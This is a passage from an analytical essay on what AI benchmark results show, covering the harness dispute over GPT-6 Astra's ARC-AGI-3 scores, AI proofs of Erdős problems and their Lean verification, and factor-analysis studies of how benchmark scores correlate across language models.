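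The adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's scores considerably. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's score in the Standard harness rose from 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every setting from medium upwards. Constantin's article for The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), adds that it scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so a good part of the benefit probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game.

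OpenAI defends the adapter by arguing that remembering what one has tried is an ordinary part of playing a game. The human testers didn't have to forget their reasoning after every move and rely on notes. OpenAI cites a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI had switched on the two memory settings.

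On the other side, ARC Prize had announced that its official leaderboard would use no special harness, because it wanted to measure the model and not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. Adapters also differ between developers, so two models tested in their own adapters haven't taken quite the same test. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of learning a game, and the adapter makes that skill less important.

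Chollet has moved some way towards OpenAI's position. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any paying user can switch on. He concedes that this makes comparisons between developers less even, and asks them to report the settings and the cost. His distinction seems right, because a memory that works equally well for office documents contains no information about the games. The adapter score is the better measure of whether GPT-6 Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, and the Standard score is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

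GPT-6 Astra did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in either harness, so Constantin's headline, that the number came from the harness and not the model, goes too far. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Turning on both memory settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, by OpenAI's measurements. With similar settings, Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, which are harder. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The often-repeated comparison of 7.8% with 99.9% exaggerates the improvement because the two scores come from different harnesses.

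An earlier experiment shows that the benefit of a harness can be hard to predict. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model write and run short programs to search the record of its own moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness.

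The harness worked almost perfectly on one new game, TR87, and was useless on another, BP35. The Decoder describes TR87 as a known environment and BP35 as an unfamiliar one, but neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The results therefore don't quite match the foundation's conclusion that success on games a harness was built for doesn't carry over to unseen games. Since the harness mainly helped the model consult its own history, the TR87 result also supports OpenAI's argument that poor memory was holding models back.

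*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation, however, takes the 97.1% score as proof that models could read the grids well enough. The score proves this for TR87, but Claude Opus 4.6 may still have misread BP35.

### How the best models play

Random search can't produce scores like these. Except for the easy first levels, the designers accepted a level only after checking that random play would win it less than once in 10,000 attempts. More selective search has had limited success. The best entry in a trial competition in the summer of 2025 was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, then explored those. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, higher than any leading language model scored at the launch, though the language models played different games.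 This narrow model did well by trying many actions, which the scoring formula penalises.

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize also read what the model wrote as it played, and found that for each game the model expressed the mechanics as logical rules and developed a shorthand to track the state of play and plan its moves. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar in July, when it translated puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

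Outside researchers had built this method into their own software. The agent in *Schema* (2026), for example, tries to infer a program that behaves like the unknown game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests whether such programs are needed by comparing four agents built around GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The foundation had predicted that models would come to use the best ideas from harnesses without needing the harness, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's written rules seem to be an example.

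The model finishes games in few actions and states their rules explicitly, which together are good evidence that it works out how a game operates. A player who hasn't understood a game can't regularly finish its later levels in half the usual number of moves. The model is learning within a session, which is evidence against the view that language models can only retrieve solutions from training.

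The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the testers and the model had different incentives. The testers received $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved, but nothing extra for using fewer actions. They had 90 minutes to play as many games as they could, so pressing a key to see what happened was often quicker than thinking. The model was scored on its number of actions, and thinking longer did not lower its score. People would have won easily if the score had measured money instead of moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, compared with roughly $20 per game for the testers.

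### The argument over AGI

At the launch news conference for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as marking the arrival of AGI ("I think it might be about this model"), Live Science reports. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, makes the narrower claim that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The company's charter sets a much wider standard, under which an AGI would work largely on its own and do better than people at most economically valuable jobs, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games, which are not a sample of those jobs.

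ARC Prize declined to draw Brockman's conclusion. It wrote that it was not claiming GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", The Next Web reports. The foundation's reason was that the games are closed and deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The real world is more open-ended.

The foundation can defend itself against the charge of changing its standard, even though it had said that its leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning 55 games efficiently is necessary for that but far from sufficient. The paper also describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap, so the series needs a new version whenever models close the old gap.

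However, if ARC Prize treats scores below 1% in March as evidence against general intelligence, it must treat scores near 100% as some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a model without general ability would be to learn the games too, after whatever practice its developers gave it. The games differ enough that such a model is less likely to succeed on them than on most benchmarks, but the results on Witness suggest that it's still quite possible.

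Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, by contrast expects the model to perform best in verifiable domains, as he writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. Chollet and his colleagues had written much the same about reasoning models in general. The success on ARC-AGI-3 is consistent with both claims, because the games are a verifiable domain: a program tracks the state of every game and registers a win at once. Anyone who can write such games can also have a model play them millions of times and reward it for winning.

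Unlike the other exact tasks described so far, the ARC-AGI-3 games require the player to discover the goal. A theorem prover is given the statement to prove, and an ImageNet classifier is given a list of possible answers. But each game's goal is already fixed in its program, and the player finds out for certain on reaching it. The player can also restart a level after a mistake, and nothing in the game changes while the player thinks. By contrast, a manager who asks for "a better plan for the spring" may not know what would count as better until the plan has upset many of the staff, and by then it may be too late to reverse it.

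## What do results on new mathematics show?

Very few kinds of task are both as new to a model and as exact as an open problem in mathematics. An ARC-AGI-3 game is new only as long as its designers keep it secret, whereas nobody has a solution to an open problem that could have got into the training data. The task is exact because the model has to prove or disprove the statement, and Lean can check the result without a stored answer.

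But a problem listed as "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

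If a problem is truly open, a model can't have copied a whole solution, but it could still have assembled one from known parts. Adamczewski and Bloom warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method, and that experts can need a long time to tell whether a proof contains a significant new idea.

### Two routes to an Olympiad medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six new problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. Past competitions are less reliable tests of a language model because their problems may have been in its training data. *MathArena* (2025) confirmed such contamination for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

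In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and its AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for proofs by trying possible next steps. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made AlphaProof more likely to try the steps in it, so it could go on to harder problems. At the Olympiad, it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them. Scientific American notes that a journal published the methods only after more than a year.

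AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a deduction program. The language model generated extra lines and points to add to a diagram, and the deduction program derived everything that followed by rule. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it helps to draw a line from the corner where the equal sides meet to the middle of the base.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both language models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. OpenAI attributed its result to general training methods and to letting the model reason for longer. Google had given Gemini worked solutions and general advice on Olympiad problems, so Gemini had some special preparation.

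The scores differ by only seven points, or one problem, but Gemini is a much broader system than AlphaProof. People had to translate the problems for AlphaProof, whereas Gemini could read them itself and can also do unrelated tasks, such as summarising a letter. No one could infer this difference from the medals alone. In the terms of the earlier Bayesian example, AlphaProof shows that $P(S \mid N)$, the chance that a specialised system would succeed, is far from negligible for Olympiad problems. The 2025 result is better evidence of breadth because Gemini didn't need people to translate the problems, not because it scored higher.

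Specialised systems have also become less necessary. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a later Google DeepMind system that attempted 353 Lean statements drawn from Erdős problems and settled nine. A much simpler version also solved those nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. The developers tested the simpler version only on problems the full system had already solved, so the comparison does not show how many of the 353 it would have solved.

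### From known answers to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of unpublished problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the model may run Python while it works and must submit its answer as a short program, which software checks. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model had a valid argument, since it may have worked out small cases and guessed the pattern.

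The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. That score corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 problems that were still unpublished.

The two scores come from different versions of the set, because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026. If all 19 had been impossible to get right as marked, the highest possible score on the original version would have been 62%. But the correction explains little of the rise, because 5% of the original 50 problems is two or three, which is less than 10% of the 31 unaffected ones.

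OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, so contamination is a concern. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 5 of those 28 and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI could not see. Training on the 28 should have produced the opposite pattern, although the other 20 may have been easier. The result does not show how OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra.

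Open problems avoid that worry, but companies tend to announce successes and keep quiet about failures, as the mathematician Terence Tao complained in a July 2026 lecture, published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed a list of problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 unsolved problems on his site, choosing conjectures hard and interesting enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

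Each model had one attempt to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. It had 72 hours, $300 of computing and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but no internet connection. A program called Comparator checked that the submission proved exactly the given statement, without redefining a term or assuming the result.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved the same two problems in all ten of its attempts at them, which suggests that its small lead was not luck. It solved three more in extra attempts with larger budgets. These attempts took the total cost to over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

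| Problem | Question, roughly | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every selection from a set of whole numbers has a different sum, how small can the largest number be? | Erdős's conjecture is false | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | If two colours almost suffice for every finite part of a network, can the whole need infinitely many? | Not always, contrary to the conjecture | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
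| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many connections force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can the number of connections grow in networks that avoid a given pattern? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The proof for problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, is short enough to outline. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that a network with $n$ points and $m$ connections contains every tree with $k$ points if

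$$m > \frac{k-2}{2}\,n$$

This is easy for $k = 3$. If there are more than $n/2$ connections, some point has at least two, and that point and two of its neighbours form the only possible tree on three points.

GPT-6 Astra's proof puts the points in an order $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and counts how often $v_1$ is connected to some $v_j$, over all possible orders. There are $2m$ ways to choose a first point and a neighbour, and $(n-1)!$ ways to order everything after the first point, so the count is $2m(n-1)!$. The proof then builds up the tree $T$ point by point to show that

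$$2m(n-1)! \le C(T) + (k-2)\,n!$$

where $C(T)$ counts the cases in which the points from $v_1$ to $v_j$ contain a copy of the tree starting at $v_1$. If the network contains no copy, $C(T)$ is zero. Dividing by $2(n-1)!$ then gives $m \le (k-2)n/2$, so any network with more connections must contain the tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

The 3% benchmark score probably understates the model's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can be harder than finding it. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem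 the proof relied on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a large batch of work that OpenAI released that month.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model produced something OpenAI thought worth publishing for about 9% of the problems. An average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

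OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts, and Sutherland also wants to see the problems the model failed to solve.

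OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction in the other two that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It says its own audit found the problems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), however, Scientific American credited outside experts with finding the error.

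About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones. The quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he read cited earlier work better than before. Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Even if an unreadable proof is correct, other mathematicians can't easily confirm it or learn from it.

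On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are examining the disproof with a third expert. All three stress that their involvement doesn't certify it, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. Another of the proofs runs to 1,147 pages and concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI has withheld it, so outsiders can't check it.

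Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results among the ten OpenAI published in August used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The proofs can still be correct, but fewer of their ideas came from the model than the citations suggested.

### What a checked proof settles

Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from the accepted rules. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Lean also can't show that an accompanying proof in English is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate with a small example:

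$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof, which factorised the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, with a request to translate it into Lean. The model instead returned a Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The theorem is true and Lean accepted the new proof, but the original proof was still wrong.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. A proof would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Bastounis and colleagues found that OpenAI's written proof differs in places from its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For example, one bound in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that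 the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Whether the allegation is true affects how new the problem was to the model, but a Lean check could not settle it.

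### The rest of a mathematician's work

Nearly all these results test whether a model can prove or disprove a given statement. Mathematicians also choose questions, make definitions and judge which results are important. For the Erdős benchmark, Erdős had asked or popularised the questions, and Bloom had decided which ones mattered.

Daniel Litt, a number theorist quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that finding the right lemma, an intermediate statement on the way to a theorem, is often much harder for him than proving it. The benchmark tests some of this ability, because GPT-6 Astra had to find the quantity it counted in the Erdős–Sós proof. But the model had a fixed target, so an intermediate step could be judged by whether it led there, while a mathematician still looking for a question has no target to use this way.

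OpenAI's model may have chosen some questions itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the October manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model can at least produce questions that experts find surprising, though people still decided which answers to publish.

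A model's ability to make definitions is harder to test. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes a thought experiment by Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and is joining OpenAI. He imagines an oracle that can settle any statement but can't make definitions. He writes that a mathematician would immediately ask it a thousand questions, and that the work would be very different from modern mathematics. Bloom's experience with problem 1 was a small example of this. GPT-6 Astra's argument used tables of fractions. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

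*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a more demanding test that Peter Sarnak proposed, in which a system would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in the 1970s using a large body of geometry that others had developed. A system that succeeded would probably have invented concepts of its own, although it might instead have found an elementary proof that everyone had missed.

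Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs are only by-products of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding. On that view, a model that produces hundreds of unreadable proofs has done little of a mathematician's work. This is overstated, because even people who can't follow a disproof can stop trying to prove the conjecture. But Collas does point to the ability to explain a result so that others can use it, which Lean can't measure.

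### Broad ability, or search with a checker?

People who see broad ability in these results can point out that the systems are general language models and that their proofs cover many fields of mathematics. The solutions also don't all rely on one method. GPT-6 Astra's four proofs for problem 126 used three distinct arguments, and two of its five solutions disproved conjectures by Erdős. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI argues that the abilities behind the unit-distance result matter beyond mathematics. This argument is reasonable because keeping a long chain of reasoning consistent is also useful in law or engineering.

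The rival explanation is that the models make many attempts and a checker picks out the good ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has probability $p = 0.01$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n = 300$ attempts succeeds is about 95%. Lean can then pick out a valid proof with little computation. A manager with 300 plans for the spring, three of them good, would have to read them all and might still choose badly. A model can therefore have a high success rate with a checker even if it is poor at identifying which attempts are good.

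Some of the evidence fits this explanation. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, and it solved none of 56 other Erdős problems in 172 attempts. OpenAI published its ten results in August and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarked that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

A checker can only select from what a model proposes. If a proof has 50 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences, far too many to try. The model has to make good proposals often enough for the search to work, and that takes mathematical skill. Luck also can't explain ten successes in ten attempts on problems 74 and 126.

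Models have also produced proofs that human referees accepted. In the second round of First Proof, a test built from unpublished results in mathematicians' own research, thirty expert referees assessed 39 proofs that four AI systems had written in ordinary language. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems had at least one proof with a passing grade. The referees also considered novelty, exposition and citations, which a Lean check does not assess.

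The results therefore show broad ability within mathematics, and the objection about search mainly limits what they imply about other fields. Developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its work automatically, so $q$, the probability that the model's specialism covers the problem, is high even when the problem is unsolved.

Mathematicians could measure how much the model depends on Lean by closely reading a random sample of the October results that lack Lean proofs and counting the errors. The three withdrawals and 14 revisions in the first days give only a minimum for the number of flawed manuscripts, because reading all 722 carefully takes far longer than a few days.

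## Does a high score on one benchmark predict performance on other tasks?

If models that do well at mathematics usually do well at law too, then a model's proofs are good evidence about the quality of its legal advice. Researchers can check this because hundreds of language models have taken the same tests. If roughly the same models score highest on most of them, a score on exact problems helps predict other scores, whatever the reason.

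### Why short tests work on people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even quite different ones. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single statistical quantity, which psychologists call the general factor, or *g*, typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance (a measure of spread) in people's scores.

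A person's score on the general factor depends little on which tests they take. General factors calculated from independently designed sets of tests have a correlation above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The general factor also predicts education, job performance and health, so an employer can learn a fair amount from an hour of puzzles about how someone will do in a job, even if the work is nothing like the test.

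Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is, but the employer can use the test without knowing who is right. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if every test drew on many small, separate abilities, because any two tests would share some of them. Others think abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well picks up more general knowledge.

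### Working out a prediction

The simplest description of such a pattern is that one ability lies behind every score. *AI Cartography* (2026), a paper on how benchmarks relate to one another, includes this one-factor model among its candidates. If we add a constant for each benchmark, the model is

$$x_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j\, g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the average score on that benchmark, so it is low for hard benchmarks. The model's level on the general factor is $g_i$, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly scores on the benchmark rise with $g_i$. The error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or training aimed at that benchmark.

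Suppose we rescale the scores on each benchmark, and $g$ itself, to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1. Two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. If their errors are unrelated, only the general factor connects them, and their correlation is the product of the loadings:

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72, \qquad 0.72^2 \approx 0.52$$

One score therefore accounts for about 52% of the variance in the other. If a model is 2 standard deviations above average on one benchmark, the best guess is that it is 1.44 above average on the other. But if the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of such models will fall between about 0.1 and 2.8 above average, which ranges from barely better than average to far ahead of nearly all other models.

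Several scores predict better than one because their errors partly cancel out. If every benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, a single score accounts for 41% of the variance in another, and the average of eleven scores accounts for about 61%. Adding more benchmarks could not raise this above 64%, because the general factor explains only 64% of the variance in the score we want to predict.

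### What factor studies of language models found

Factor analysis is a way to look for a few hidden quantities that would explain the correlations among many scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and three co-authors applied it to 29 language models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed those that were too alike, which left 591. They tried to sort the tests into the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A general factor plus one narrower factor fitted better. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the general factor achievement, meaning what a model has learned, rather than intelligence.

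Later studies used more models or newer ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford thesis posted online in February 2026, analysed 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of question, from logic to spotting sarcasm. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used the scores that Artificial Analysis was publishing in July 2026, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the same company.

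| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and co-authors, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Exploratory factor analysis | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Exploratory factor analysis | 72% of shared variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | 75% of all variance |
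| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Principal components | 79% of all variance |

In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the scores to decide which tests go together, while in a confirmatory analysis they test a grouping chosen in advance. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance.

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. A factor's share of "shared" variance is larger than its share of all variance, because shared variance leaves out whatever is peculiar to a single test. Using only a few tests also inflates the figure, since the largest component of five unrelated tests would have a share of 20%. Researchers also disagree on how many smaller factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one factor with almost 70% of the variance,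 but up to three that were larger than chance would produce. Still, one factor is dominant in every study since 2024, and its share is generally larger than the 40–60% found in people.

Four of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's analysis are meant to resemble paid work, including GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which a model works through a computer's command line. For each of the four, Zhu predicted the scores of models left out of the calculation from their average on the other eleven benchmarks. These predictions accounted for 77% of the variance in scores, compared with 46% for predictions from release date and size alone. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, so a score on a single benchmark would account for only about 62%.

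This is the best evidence here that benchmark scores carry over to other kinds of task. However, the eleven predictors always included the other three work-like benchmarks, so the 77% doesn't measure how well academic tests alone would predict the work-like ones. The figure for academic tests alone probably wouldn't be much lower, because Zhu found that the work-like benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

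### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the idea of a single factor to rank models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index builds on a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which put 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. The expected score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_j (C_i - D_j)}}$$

where $C_i$ is the model's capability, $D_j$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The curve is S-shaped because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one for which $\alpha_j(C_i - D_j)$ is 2 scores 88%.

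This method doesn't require every model to take the same tests. GPT-4 is too old to have scores on many recent benchmarks, and the easy tests of 2022 would reveal little about a 2026 model. But some models released in between have taken both old and new tests, and their scores show how much harder the new ones are.

The index can't be evidence that a general factor exists, because its designers assumed one when they built it. The calculation would produce a ranking even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. A single number also hides differences between models. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles but very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

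### What the correlations may reflect

If researchers tested the vocabulary and sprinting speed of children aged five to fifteen, the two scores would correlate strongly, because older children do better at both. Among ten-year-olds, the scores might hardly correlate. Language models vary in size and release date much as these children vary in age, so their scores on two benchmarks could correlate for a similar reason.

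Kearns found that model size, measured by the number of parameters, accounted for 47% of the variance in the main factor. After adjusting for size, the average correlation between two tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among models of the same size, a score on one test would therefore account for about 23% of the variance in another, compared with 41% across models of all sizes.

About half of the general factor's variance is unrelated to model size, and the tests still correlate after adjusting for size, so Kearns goes too far in concluding that the factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. Size may also matter because it makes a model better at many things, in which case adjusting for it removes some of the general ability that the researcher was looking for. Kearns's alternative, in which size affects several separate abilities, predicted scores on omitted tests slightly better than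 a principal component analysis did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Companies rarely publish the size of their strongest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The date accounted for about half of the variance in the main factor. Removing its effect lowered the proportion of shared variance that the factor explained from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with only 96 models the true drop could be anywhere from 0 to 33 percentage points. Krakauer made a similar adjustment with 19 models, and the proportion fell from 90% to 77%. A benchmark score therefore still helps predict performance on other tasks among models released in the same month, though less than among models released years apart.

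Krakauer thinks that models are becoming more specialised. On a set of four tests, the main factor accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. Krakauer also removed the main factor from the scores on five tests and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. When five tests have nearly equal weights on the main factor, each model's remaining scores must roughly cancel out, which alone would produce an average of about −0.25.

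Shared training data could also make scores rise and fall together. Krakauer points out that developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, know the popular benchmarks, and work to improve their results on them. If a company prepares a model for tests of mathematics, programming and science at once, the three scores will rise together even if the skills have little in common.

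If bigger models are better at nearly everything, a high score should predict good performance even on tasks that no developer has thought about. But if developers are raising several scores separately, a high score mostly predicts results on other well-known tests. Zhu and Kearns both left some benchmarks out of their calculations and then predicted the scores on them, but developers could have prepared for those benchmarks like any others. A better test would be to predict scores on private questions written after the models were released.

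### Adding an image classifier

All these studies sampled language models, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose four language models score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on naming the objects in pictures, and 40, 50, 60 and 70 on mathematics. The correlation between the two tests is 1. If we add an image classifier that scores 98 on the pictures and 0 on mathematics, the correlation falls to −0.48, which means a high score on the pictures tends to go with a low score on mathematics.

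One unusual system affects the correlation less in a larger sample. With a hundred language models spread evenly over the same four pairs of scores, adding the classifier would still lower the correlation from 1 to 0.74. If every system in the sample were a specialist, good at one test and very poor at the rest, there would be no general factor.

The general factor in benchmark scores is real, but it describes language models that developers have built in broadly similar ways. Spearman's finding is likewise true of people, even though it would disappear if someone added enough pocket calculators to the sample. The factor in benchmark scores helps to predict the scores of another model of the same kind. It did not help to predict the performance of AlphaProof, which could not read its Olympiad problems until people had translated them.

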